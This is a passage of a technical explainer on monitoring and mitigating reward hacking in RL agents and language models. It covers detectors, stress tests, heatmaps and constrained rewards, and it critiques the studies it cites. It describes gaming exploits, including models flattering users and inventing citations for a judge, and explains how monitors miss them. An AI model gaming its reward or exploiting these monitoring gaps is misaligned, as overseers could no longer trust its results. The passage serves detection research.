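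A looping agent is very predictable, so its perplexity may not rise at all. Suppose a boat in a lagoon repeatedly steers left, left, straight, and boats on the course take long bends in the same pattern. In normal play, "straight" then follows "left, left" with a probability of, say, 0.8, "left" follows "left, straight" with 0.7, and "left" follows "straight, left" with 0.9. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.80, so the perplexity is about 1.26. If normal episodes have a mean perplexity of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean is 2.8, and the boat would not set off the alarm however long it circled.

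On a course with few left-hand bends, the same three probabilities might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The perplexity would then be 7.9, far above the threshold. So the detector catches a loop only if the loop's moves are rare in normal play.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026), the conference version of the study, includes a test on famous exploits, with results that fit this analysis. The researchers recreated the CoastRunners loop and report that the ratio detector caught it by comparing points with progress towards finishing the race. The action-sequence detector caught an agent that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing, because pausing is uncommon in normal play. That result depends on the recordings. If they had contained a few long pauses, a third pause would nearly always have followed two in a row, and an endless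 pause would have had a perplexity close to 1.

An alarm for unusually low perplexity would catch the boat. With the same margin of two standard deviations, the lower limit in the first example would be 1.6, and the boat's perplexity was 1.26. However, the alarm would also flag an agent whose steering had become steadier with practice. No threshold on sequences of three actions would detect the Road Runner agent that dies on purpose to replay a level, because that pattern stretches over whole lives.

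### What the six detectors caught

Shihab and colleagues ran five learning algorithms in 15 environments: five Atari games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Pac-Man and Asteroids), four simulations of robots learning to move, three grid worlds, and three test environments made for the study. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The rate was 28.7% in the Atari games and 16.2% in the robot simulations. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

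The researchers turned each detector's output into a probability, using a curve fitted to labelled episodes, and combined the six detectors by voting. The combined system had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, for an F1 of 0.800. The table breaks these figures down by the type of hacking each detector targets. The last column gives the system's F1 without that detector.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | AUROC | System's F1 without it |
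|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-to-true ratio | 82.3% | 87.1% | 84.7% | 0.758 |
| Correlation | 78.9% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 0.759 |
| Action sequences | 77.6% | 81.2% | 79.8% | 0.787 |
| Score limits | 75.1% | 79.8% | 78.5% | 0.789 |
| Reward statistics | 72.1% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 0.792 |
| Integrity checks | 81.2% | 84.7% | 83.4% | 0.796 |

Removing either of the two detectors that need the true reward lowers F1 by about four points, while removing any other detector lowers it by 1.3 points or less. The researchers never removed both at once, which is the test most developers would want, because they have no true reward to give the monitor. Developers who do have one could simply watch whether it falls.

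General-purpose anomaly detectors did worse on the same episodes. An isolation forest on its own had an F1 of 0.672. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal episodes, had 0.653. An autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct normal play and flags episodes it reconstructs poorly, had 0.696. In the conference version, Akter and colleagues added a policy that imitates expert players and measured how far each agent differed from it, much as in the comparisons with trusted agents. This method had the best F1 of the four, 0.705. As described, none of the four receives the true reward, so part of the combined system's lead probably comes from having that information.

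Akter and colleagues also examined 50 false alarms and 50 missed cases by hand. New but legitimate strategies caused 42% of the false alarms. In one, a simulated robot's attempts to run backwards early in training set off the action-sequence detector but eventually led to a gait that used 12% less energy. Noisy rewards caused another 28%, and agents that were merely bad at the task caused 18%. Among the missed cases, 38% were subtle hacks that stayed under the ratio detector's threshold, 26% were new kinds of exploit, such as bugs specific to one environment, and 22% developed too slowly for the sliding windows to detect. Hacking usually emerged gradually (67% of cases), though it emerged suddenly in 24% and on and off in the rest.

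The detectors also do worse on games they weren't trained on. One trained on the robots and tested on Atari had an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.82 for one trained on Atari. The headline figures come from an easier test that held out combinations of environment and algorithm, so a detector tested on one algorithm's Breakout games could have been trained on another's.

### When exploits are rare

Precision falls as exploits become rarer, and hacking was common in this study. Its hacking rate, precision and recall together imply a false-positive rate of about 6.1%. In 10,000 episodes, 2,130 would involve hacking, and with a recall of 81.7% the system would catch about 1,740 of them. With a precision of 78.4%, it would also raise about 480 false alarms among the 7,870 clean episodes.

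The next table keeps the recall and the false-positive rate fixed and changes only how common hacking is.

| Episodes with hacking | Correct alarms per 10,000 episodes | False alarms per 10,000 episodes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 1,740 | 480 | 78% |
| 5% | 409 | 579 | 41% |
| 1% | 82 | 603 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 609 | 1% |

At a hacking rate of 1%, a reviewer would have to watch about eight flagged episodes to find one exploit. Shihab and colleagues estimate that raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase precision to 85–90% and reduce recall to 65–70%. Even with 90% precision and 65% recall in their data, precision at a 1% hacking rate would still be only about 25%.

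Looking at several episodes together may work better. Once an agent finds an exploit, it tends to use it again, so hacking can be rare across all training runs but common within one. Suppose the monitor alerts a human only when at least five of an agent's last ten episodes raise an alarm. If errors were independent, it would alert a human in about one in 6,000 checks of a clean agent, and in more than 99% of checks of an agent that hacks in every episode. But errors are not independent, because an agent with a new legitimate strategy will also use it again and raise the same false alarm each time.

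### Doubts about the figures

Experts labelled only 2,156 of the study's 15,247 episodes. The researchers counted each of the other 13,091 as hacking if at least three of their own six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and compute precision and recall only from the expert labels. But the hacking rates in their summary, 18.4% to 31.2% across environments, come from all 15,247 episodes, most of which the detectors labelled.

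The 15,247 episodes come from 750 training runs (15 environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds), or about 20 episodes per run. The researchers say that hacking mostly emerged between episodes 200 and 800, so the recorded episodes must be a selection from much longer runs. The 21.3% hacking rate depends on how the researchers selected these episodes, which they do not describe.

One of their examples is also hard to reconcile with the rules of Breakout. They describe an agent that tunnelled through the bricks and then let the ball bounce indefinitely, continuously gaining points while making no progress on the level. In ordinary Breakout, points come only from breaking bricks, and breaking all of them clears the level.

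Some of the reported statistics are inconsistent. The July 2025 version gives the combined system's AUROC as 0.808 in a table and 0.863 in a chart caption. The conference version gives 0.808 in both places, but reports an overall false-positive rate of 18%, three times what the system's precision and recall imply. Shihab and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.18 for the combined probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the reported score refers to the labelled episodes, it is slightly worse than the 0.17 from giving every episode a 21.3% chance of hacking.

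The most important discrepancy is over which method produced the results. In July 2025, Shihab and colleagues attributed the 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall to the six detectors. Since January 2026, their abstract has attributed the same figures, on the same 2,156 episodes, to the Evaluator Stress Test, which changes features of the game and checks whether the score persists. None of the six detectors changes the game. The appendices of the conference version still attribute the figures to the six detectors and report the same ablations, so the figures are best read as evidence about the detectors, not the stress test.

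No other group seems to have tested the six detectors on its own agents. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites the study but does not repeat it, and a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes it only as a perturbation method. Akter and colleagues wrote in the conference version that the code "will be released upon acceptance". In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the paper, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) confirm that they did not publish the full instructions to their annotators.

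A replication should also report results for each game separately. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public collections of reward hacking by language models and warned that a detector can raise its pooled AUROC by telling the sources apart. The same could happen here. With equal numbers of Atari and robot episodes and the study's hacking rates, a detector that gave every Atari episode a higher anomaly score than every robot episode would have an AUROC of 59%, even if it could not recognise any exploits.

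### Comparing early and late training

Monitors that judge each episode separately are poorly suited to detecting hacking that develops gradually. Wang and colleagues studied this problem in language models instead of game-playing agents. They rewarded a small model for the quality of its answers and added a hidden bonus for a superficial feature, such as particular words or praise for its own answer. Because they had planted the flaw, they could track the true reward and identify when hacking began. They defined this as the first training step at which two measures both passed set thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the true reward, and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the feature.

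Two monitors that read each step's outputs in isolation missed the hacking in three of six runs, although one of them also had access to the score. Wang and colleagues then built a language-model agent that compares outputs from early and late in training, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how often it appears, and narrows down when it began. The best version of the agent found the onset in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. The true onsets were between steps 68 and 478. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison did not test how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run.

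The same approach could work for games, where a reviewer might notice that a boat now spends most of the race turning left. But an agent's play also changes during training for good reasons, and a monitor needs a way to discount those changes. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) addressed a similar problem within single episodes in *OOD-RL-Bench*. They inserted faults, such as corrupted observations, into episodes of a lunar-landing game and tested eight anomaly detectors on them. A detector's scores can rise towards the end of an episode even when nothing is wrong, so comparing later scores with earlier ones can falsely suggest that it has detected a fault. They therefore compared each score with the score at the same moment in a fault-free episode with the same random seed. This correction lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

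A larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), tested 15 detectors in six environments, including a small version of Breakout. Eight of the 15 appeared to detect a fault in the later part of episodes that had none. Shihab and colleagues' detectors have not been tested this way, even though the correlation detector's baseline comes from early training, when agents play badly. An equivalent test would compare an agent with an otherwise identical one, at the same stage of training, that had learned from a reward without the flaw.

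### Monitoring how the game responds

The detector that Mittag and colleagues recommend from this study learns how the game responds to actions. A neural network trained on normal episodes predicts how the state s will change after action a, and the detector computes how improbable the actual change was, iₜ = −log q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). It then compares this number with its normal mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at the same time step:

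zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t).

The anomaly score is the average of the last 20 values of z. Because of the absolute value, the score rises when events are unusually easy to predict as well as when they are unusually hard. The perplexity detector lacks this correction. A closely related detector with a second network that predicts backwards in time had the highest average AUROC of the 15, at 0.958. The simpler version's average AUROC was not significantly different, and it detected faults sooner.

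These results come from tests with broken sensors, failing controls and altered physics, and they apply to only some exploits. The Riverraid bug that halts the plane while the simulator keeps running might well stand out, because planes in normal episodes keep moving. But a boat in the lagoon obeys the same physics as a boat on the course, so the network could predict its movements well. Mittag and colleagues recognise this limitation and tried adding a second score for unfamiliar combinations of state and action, an approach similar to comparing where two agents go, but it brought no discernible benefit. However, they inserted every fault into the play of an agent that had already finished training, so none of their tests involved an agent that had learned to go somewhere new because doing so earned more reward.

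## Changing the game and inspecting what the agent attends to

A developer who controls the game can change it to test whether an agent relies on an exploit. The CoastRunners agent timed its laps to reach three targets just as they reappeared. If the targets took half a second longer to return, a boat that relied on the old timing would arrive too early and score much less, while a boat racing around the course would lose very little.

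In a stress test, the tester makes small changes to the game's physics, its boundaries or the images the agent receives, then runs the agent again. If a small change destroys a high score, the agent probably earned it by exploiting a flaw. This inference can be wrong, because some exploits still work after every change and some agents that use no exploit score badly after a trivial one.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

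The Evaluator Stress Test, which Shihab and colleagues added to their study in January 2026, quantifies this idea using two kinds of change. An exploitable change alters something the agent may be abusing, such as the delay to the targets, but leaves the intended task alone. A content change alters the intended task, for example by adding a bend to the course, but leaves the abusable features alone.

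Let J be the agent's score in the original game, and let J_exp and J_con be its average scores after several changes of each kind. The exploitable sensitivity is Δ_exp = J − J_exp, the content sensitivity is Δ_con = J − J_con, and the test statistic is

G = Δ_exp / (Δ_exp + Δ_con + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score depends mostly on features an agent could abuse. The test raises an alarm when G exceeds a threshold τ, which the researchers chose by maximising F1 on labelled examples. In their tests on language models, the threshold was 0.6.

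The table works through two invented boats.

| | Boat in the lagoon | Boat that races |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Average after exploitable changes | 300 | 940 |
| Average after content changes | 1,100 | 760 |
| Exploitable sensitivity | 900 | 60 |
| Content sensitivity | 100 | 240 |
| G | 0.90 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the test flags the boat in the lagoon and passes the other one.

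The paper describes G as a number between 0 and 1, but this holds only if neither kind of change raises the score. In one of its own examples, a language model's answer padded with bullet points and headers has an exploitable sensitivity of 0.31 and a content sensitivity of −0.12, so G is about 1.6, which still correctly raises the alarm. But if the content changes had raised the lagoon boat's score by 1,000 points, G would be 900/(900 − 1,000) = −9, and the boat would pass the test. G also doesn't reflect the size of the drop. Sensitivities of 3 and 1 point give a G of 0.75, even though a loss of 3 points in 1,200 is probably noise. A tester should therefore look at both sensitivities as well as G.

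Shihab and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee. If G exceeds τ, the proxy should exceed the true value by at least τ/(1 − τ) × Δ_con, minus an error term, where Δ_con is the content sensitivity. With a threshold of 0.6, the first term is 1.5 times the content sensitivity. But an agent that ignores the intended task completely has a content sensitivity of zero, so the bound guarantees nothing in the most blatant cases. The bound also requires both rewards to be on the same scale, which points and finishing positions are not. In the proof, they drop a term without showing that it can't be negative.

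### What the researchers changed

The paper describes changes to language models' answers, such as turning paragraphs into bullet points and removing headers. The changes keep the length within 5% of the original, and automated checks then confirm that the meaning hasn't changed.

It gives far less detail about games. The main text lists physics parameters, boundary conditions and observation noise as things to change, and mentions physical limits as a check that the changes are valid. The appendices on reinforcement learning describe the six detectors but don't list the changes made to any particular game, their size, or the G of any agent. Anyone applying the stress test to Breakout would have to design the changes from scratch and find a new threshold.

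### Exploits that survive every change

Shihab and colleagues measured one important weakness of the stress test, though only in language models. They collected 150 examples each of three behaviours that an AI judge scores highly regardless of formatting: stating falsehoods confidently, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and inventing citations. The test caught 14%, 12% and 18% of them respectively, compared with 76% of the cases that did depend on formatting. Removing the bullet points from an answer doesn't remove an invented citation, so the judge still scores it highly.

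The same limit should apply to games because it follows from the formula. If an exploit earns as much after every exploitable change as it did before, Δ_exp is zero and so is G, however badly the agent behaves.

The Atari game Kangaroo has an exploit that would probably still work after most small changes to the game. The player controls a mother kangaroo who is meant to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that punching monkeys earns more in total than climbing up to the joey. Their agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch, earning fairly high scores without completing a level. Slightly stronger gravity or a noisier picture would not change the number of points earned for punching a monkey.

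Small changes to physics are therefore better suited to finding bugs than bad rewards, because a bug may depend on an exact position or speed, while a reward with the wrong weights is wrong in every version of the game. Even an exploit that depends on timing could survive if the agent adapts. For example, a boat that watched the targets and waited for them would lose little from a delay.

In the language-model tests, a detector that tracked the correlation between the judge's scores and human judgements caught 67–71% of the stable exploits. But it requires human judgements, much as the ratio and correlation detectors for games require the true reward.

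### Honest agents that collapse

A tester who suspects the Kangaroo exploit can make a more targeted change by removing the monkeys. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made this and more than 200 other changes to 33 Atari games by editing the emulator's memory while the games ran. Most of the changes make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The table shows typical scores for agents that were trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and saw the changed games only after training.

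| Game | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turned red | 391 | 4 |
| Breakout | All bricks turned red | 391 | 413 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 | −15 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 | 8 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Most of the agents' chickens failed to cross even when the traffic was stationary.

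People coped with the changes much better than the agents did. About 130 volunteers each practised one of 15 games, played it for 15 minutes, and then played a changed version. Average scores rose in 13 of the games and fell in two, one with extra police cars and one with a new maze. Extra practice may explain some of the improvement, but the results make it unlikely that the agents failed because the games had become harder.

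The Kangaroo and Breakout agents both lost nearly all their points, but for different reasons. With the monkeys and coconuts removed, an agent trying to reach the joey would have a clear path. The Kangaroo agent scored nothing, which fits the evidence that it had learned to punch monkeys instead. The Breakout agent had learned to break bricks, as its designers wanted, but could not cope with a red ball.

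The stress test would probably flag the Breakout agent anyway. If recolouring counts as an exploitable change, Δ_exp is 391 − 4 = 387. G then exceeds 0.6 unless the content changes lower the agent's score by at least 258 points, or about two-thirds.

This kind of false alarm is mostly a problem for games. Reformatting a language model's finished answer tests the judge, because the model doesn't have to write anything new. A game agent has to play the changed game, so its score can fall because the game is unfamiliar or because an exploit has stopped working.

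Pong is a subtler case. Delfosse and colleagues found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated. Agents learn to position their paddle by watching the opponent's, and when the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agents played no better than random. The agents relied on an unreliable visual cue, but they still won points by returning the ball, as the designers intended. They were therefore not exploiting the reward, although both groups of researchers call this misalignment.

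The repairs also differed. For Pong, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the agent's input, and the retrained agent could play with or without a visible opponent. For Kangaroo, they had to add reward points for getting closer to the joey.

Testers can reduce false alarms by comparing a suspicious agent with others. Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained with six different algorithms on the game with the red paddle and ball. Five of the six lost about 95% or more of their points, and the best, IMPALA, kept only a quarter. A collapse after that change is therefore normal and is weak evidence of cheating. An agent's collapse would be stronger evidence if other agents did not collapse after the same change.

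A random player provides another useful baseline, because a change can make points easier or harder for anyone to get. Blüml and colleagues calculate the change in performance as

[(M_after − R_after) − (M_before − R_before)] / |M_before − R_before|,

where M is the agent's score and R is a random player's score. If a random player scored −21 in both versions of Pong, the lowest score possible, the PPO agent's change would be (6 − 39)/39, or −85%.

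### Seeing which pixels drive a decision

A stress test requires a guess about what the agent might rely on. A heatmap, which colours each pixel on the screen by how much it contributed to the agent's choice of action, can suggest one.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made heatmaps for Atari agents with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. The agent's network receives the last four frames of the game and outputs, for each possible action, an estimate of the future reward. The method takes the estimate for the chosen action and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, then divides their shares among the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. If neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ to the input of neuron j, and neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, then

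Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. The pixels' shares add up to the original estimate. For the Atari agents, the researchers counted only positive contributions.

### A pinball player that ignores the flippers

In Video Pinball, a player can hit the ball with flippers or nudge the whole table. Too much nudging causes a "tilt", which ends play with that ball. As training went on, the heatmaps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and gradually stopped highlighting the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at the games that produced these maps and found the agent played entirely by nudging.

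The agent first steered the ball through a pipe at the top right four times, which earned an extra ball. Then it moved the ball to the left side and nudged it back and forth through another scoring switch indefinitely without causing a tilt. A real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong shoves, but the Atari version allows more nudging.

A viewer can see on video that the ball goes back and forth, and a count of the agent's actions would show how it controlled the ball. The heatmaps added a clue about how the agent decided when to switch sides. At first they highlighted icons at the bottom of the screen, which change each time the ball passes through the pipe. After the fourth pass, the highlighting moved from the icons to the switch on the left. The heatmaps also helped the researchers find the relevant games. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that working out the strategy from video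 alone would take many more games. One could test this by giving some viewers the heatmaps and others only the video.

The heatmaps could not show that the strategy was an exploit, because a skilled human aiming for the same switch might also concentrate on it. Someone can object to the agent's play only if they know that pinball players are supposed to use the flippers.

### A Breakout player that gets stuck

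The same researchers studied an agent that learned a well-known Breakout strategy, which is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball through it, so that the ball bounces around above the bricks and scores quickly. People use this strategy too, and it is not an exploit.

To track how the strategy developed, the researchers measured each object's share of relevance and divided it by the object's share of the screen. A value of 1 means an object gets as much attention as its size would predict. Attention rose first for the ball, then for the paddle, and, after roughly 40 to 50 training epochs of 100,000 updates each, for the tunnel. A developer could plot this ratio to spot when an agent changes its strategy, but would still have to check whether the new strategy is legitimate.

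The tunnelling agent had an unrelated fault: it didn't press the button to serve a new ball if it lost one late in the game while its paddle was away from the centre. In one recorded case, it kept steering right with the paddle already against the edge. Nothing on the screen changed, so the network received the same input and produced the same action forever.

The normal test procedure hid this fault because it replaced 10% of the agent's actions with random ones. If all four actions are equally likely, a random serve comes up about once every 40 decisions, or in less than three seconds of play. Turning off the random actions reveals the fault. The stall earns no points, so it is a sign of brittleness rather than reward hacking. Anyone watching would notice the stall, but the heatmaps also suggest a cause. Relevance on the paddle fell to almost nothing after the ball disappeared, as if the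 network had stopped tracking the paddle.

### How reliable are the maps?

Different kinds of heatmap can disagree about the same agent. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried a common alternative that measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output. These maps gave the tunnel no weight at any stage of training, so a reviewer who relied on them would have missed the change in strategy.

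Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested explanations based on heatmaps by changing the game. They used rebuilt versions of Breakout and Amidar, a maze game, in which they could move objects and edit the score. Their Breakout agent's heatmap highlighted the area around a tunnel in the bricks, which seemed to show that the agent was aiming for it. To test this, they moved the bricks sideways, along with the tunnel. The highlighting did not reliably follow. It weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right, so it depended on the location as well as on the tunnel.

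In Amidar, the heatmaps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's results changed by different amounts, often because it died early, but the heatmaps over the score hardly changed. The heatmaps correctly showed that the score mattered but gave almost no indication of how. They also seemed to highlight enemies more strongly as the enemies approached the player. When the researchers measured the distances and then moved the enemies, they found almost no relationship between distance and highlighting.

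Atrey and colleagues tested three kinds of heatmap, not including layer-wise relevance propagation, but the problem of interpretation is broader. In Pong, the heatmaps that Delfosse and colleagues examined highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. Only hiding the opponent revealed how much the agents depended on it. Atrey and colleagues also found 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on heatmaps in 11 papers, and only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

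They recommend using heatmaps to generate hypotheses and then changing the game to test them. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar with an image classifier whose heatmaps suggested that it recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier called the car a horse.

If the pinball agent relies on nudging and ignores the flippers, as hypothesized, a stricter tilt limit should ruin its score, while hiding the flippers should make no difference. If hiding them did lower the score, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might be using the flippers or might just play worse on an unfamiliar screen.

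## Scoring several objectives separately

Heatmaps don't show how people are supposed to play a game, but a designer can supply that information by keeping more than one score. In a boat race, one score could count the targets a boat hits, while another measures how much of the course it covers.

A vector reward has several components, so the agent receives a list of numbers (r₁, …, r_k) after each action instead of a single number. Adding up each component separately over an episode gives a vector return (G₁, …, G_k).

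Developers can use the separate scores to monitor the agent, leaving the training reward unchanged and watching for one score that rises sharply while another falls. They can also train the agent on these scores, so that the exploit no longer gives it a higher reward. Training on the scores is harder than monitoring them, because the designer has to decide how much of one objective to give up for another.

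### Watching the components

Suppose a boat that finishes the race makes 10 pickups, while a boat that circles in the lagoon makes 60 and covers none of the course. The training reward is the number of pickups plus a bonus of 20 for finishing. When the agent learns to circle, its total reward doubles from 30 to 60, which looks like progress. On separate charts, pickups rise from 10 to 60 and course coverage falls from 100% to zero.

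Unlike the ratio and correlation detectors, this monitor doesn't need a complete true reward. Coverage ignores speed and finishing position, but it is enough to detect the lagoon exploit. The monitor would not detect a boat that rams its rivals on the way to the finish, because neither score measures contact.

In the July 2025 version of their study, Shihab and colleagues report a similar split in a simulated competitive game. Agents won 89% of the time but scored only 23% for gameplay quality. The paper does not explain how it measured quality, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

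A monitor also needs limits, since a good agent may give up a little of one objective to gain a lot of another. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 from a one-sentence description of good racing. They trained agents on these functions and measured each agent's finishing position, time in contact with other cars and time off the course. They set the limits on contact and off-course time at the highest values among five separately trained versions of GT Sophy, a trusted Sony AI agent that had beaten some of the world's best players. They counted any agent that exceeded either limit as finishing last.

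| How the system chose reward functions | Agents within both limits | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several candidates per round, with human feedback | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One candidate per round, with human feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several candidates per round, with feedback from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Ma and colleagues added the limit on off-course time because some agents were gaining an advantage from illegal shortcuts. Cutting a corner involves no contact with other cars, so the contact limit alone would not have ruled out these agents. They also ranked each agent's 100 test races by performance and kept only the middle half. This makes the averages steadier but could hide misbehavior that occurs in only a few races.

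### Weights, constraints and thresholds

The most common way to train on several objectives is to add them up with weights, w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + …. If n is the number of pickups, c is the share of the course covered, and w is the value of the whole course in pickups, the boat's score is n + wc. A boat that finishes scores 10 + w and a boat that circles scores 60, so finishing scores higher only if w is greater than 50. With a weight of 20, the boat still circles in the lagoon, even though the designer included the right objective.

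Too large a weight can also produce unwanted behavior. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes agents that received a fixed penalty for touching a wall. They ignored the penalty when it was too small, and braked and stood still when it was too large. The researchers replaced it with a penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, so that a gentle scrape incurred a much smaller penalty than a crash.

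Some policies cannot get the highest score under any weight. A third boat that covers 90% of the course and makes 14 pickups, for example, would score 14 + 0.9w. It would need w below 40 to beat the finishing boat and above about 51 to beat the circling boat, so it can never beat both. At w = 50, the other two boats both score 60 and this one scores 59. On a graph of pickups against coverage, it lies just below the straight line between the other two, and a point below such a line never has the highest weighted sum.

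A designer who wants as many pickups as possible from a boat that completes most of the course can use a constraint instead:

maximise n, subject to c ≥ 0.9.

Of the three boats, this constraint selects the one with 14 pickups. The designer could instead rank the objectives and give the more important ones a threshold. For the boats, the designer would first compare coverage, treating everything above 90% as equal, and then use pickups to break ties. This rule selects the same boat. If no boat reaches 90%, the constraint has no solution, but the ranked rule still selects the boat with the highest coverage.

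### Judging each episode

The constraint has a loophole if it applies to averages. A boat that finishes nine races in ten and circles in the lagoon in the tenth covers 90% of the course on average. Its average number of pickups is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15, so it beats the boat that makes 14 pickups in every race.

Let u be a function that turns a race's scores G into a single value, here the number of pickups if coverage is at least 90% and zero otherwise. Applying u to the average scores gives u(E[G]), which is 15 for the mixed boat. Applying u to each race and then averaging gives E[u(G)], which is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The boat with 14 pickups gets 14 either way. If u is a weighted sum, the two calculations always agree, so a weighted sum cannot encode the requirement that every race be acceptable.

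Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested this difference in Craftax, a survival game. One task counted killing a harmless creature, such as a cow, as a violation. Agents can easily get food by killing creatures, but they can also farm plants. Agents trained only on the game score killed at least one creature in 95% of episodes.

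The researchers then trained agents with a weighted sum, with a limit on average kills, and with a budget of one kill per episode. To enforce the average limit, the training program raises the penalty for killing while the average is too high and lowers it again afterwards. For the budget, an episode with game score R and v kills has the value

u = σ(12(1.5 − v)) × R − v, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

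The factor σ is about 0.998 after one kill and 0.002 after two. An episode with a score of 34 is therefore worth about 33 with one kill and about −2 with two. After each step, the agent receives the change in u as its reward. It also sees its running totals, because its best action depends on whether it has used up its budget.

| Training method | Average score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
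|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The comparison that makes the weighted sum look worst is uneven. Singh and colleagues argue that it favors the weighted sum, whose average score is higher. However, agents in this task score higher partly by killing more, and the weighted-sum agent killed nearly twice as often per step as the other two. The two kinds of limit are easier to compare because their agents' scores and kill rates almost match. In roughly 2,400 episodes each, the agents with the average limit went over budget about 31 times and the agents with the episode budget about 10 times.

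The gap was wider in a second task, which limited how much wood an agent could harvest. Under the average limit, 55% of episodes had more than one violation, compared with 10% under the episode budget. But one training run in this task collapsed, and there were only three runs per setting. Singh and colleagues also tested whether seeing the running totals was enough to explain the result. Agents trained on a weighted sum did not match those with an episode budget, even when they were given the totals.

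### Penalising a known exploit

If a designer knows how an agent cheats, they can define a cost function that targets the cheating directly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small task in which such a cost measures the gap between proxy and true reward exactly. A robot has 40 steps to clean a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that look clean, so picking up or covering a piece of dirt raises the proxy reward by 1. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin.

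The cost is 1 for each piece the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying a piece at the end. Every piece that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's possession, so

rise in sensor score = deliveries + cost.

If a designer could cap the cost at K, deliveries in every episode would be at least the rise in sensor score minus K. Osei's experiment subtracted 2 from the reward for each unit of cost instead of using a hard cap, so the agent gained 1 and lost 2 for covering a piece of dirt.

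An agent trained only on the sensor scored 23 out of 24 on it by covering two pieces, but delivered nothing. The penalised agent also scored 23, but it delivered two pieces and covered none.

The penalty may not explain all of the difference between the two agents. Only the penalised agent learned from recordings of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, and it trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. In an earlier version of the experiment, new data overwrote those recordings, and the penalised agent's deliveries fell back towards the level of the unpenalised agent.

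The paper also makes two errors in describing the final runs. It says the penalised agent delivered all the dirt it picked up, but that agent covered nothing and had a total cost of 1, so it must have ended the episode carrying a piece. The other agent's sensor score rose by 3, from 20 to 23, but the check of the equation lists a rise of 2.

Both agents cleaned the same fixed layout, so the experiment does not show whether the fix works in a different room. The guarantee also depends on the cost covering every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could push dirt into a blind spot, the sensor score would rise even though the robot delivered nothing and incurred no cost.

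### How much hacking the larger study prevented

Shihab and colleagues tested separate objectives on a larger scale, along with several other changes to training.

| Change to training | Reduction in hacking | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
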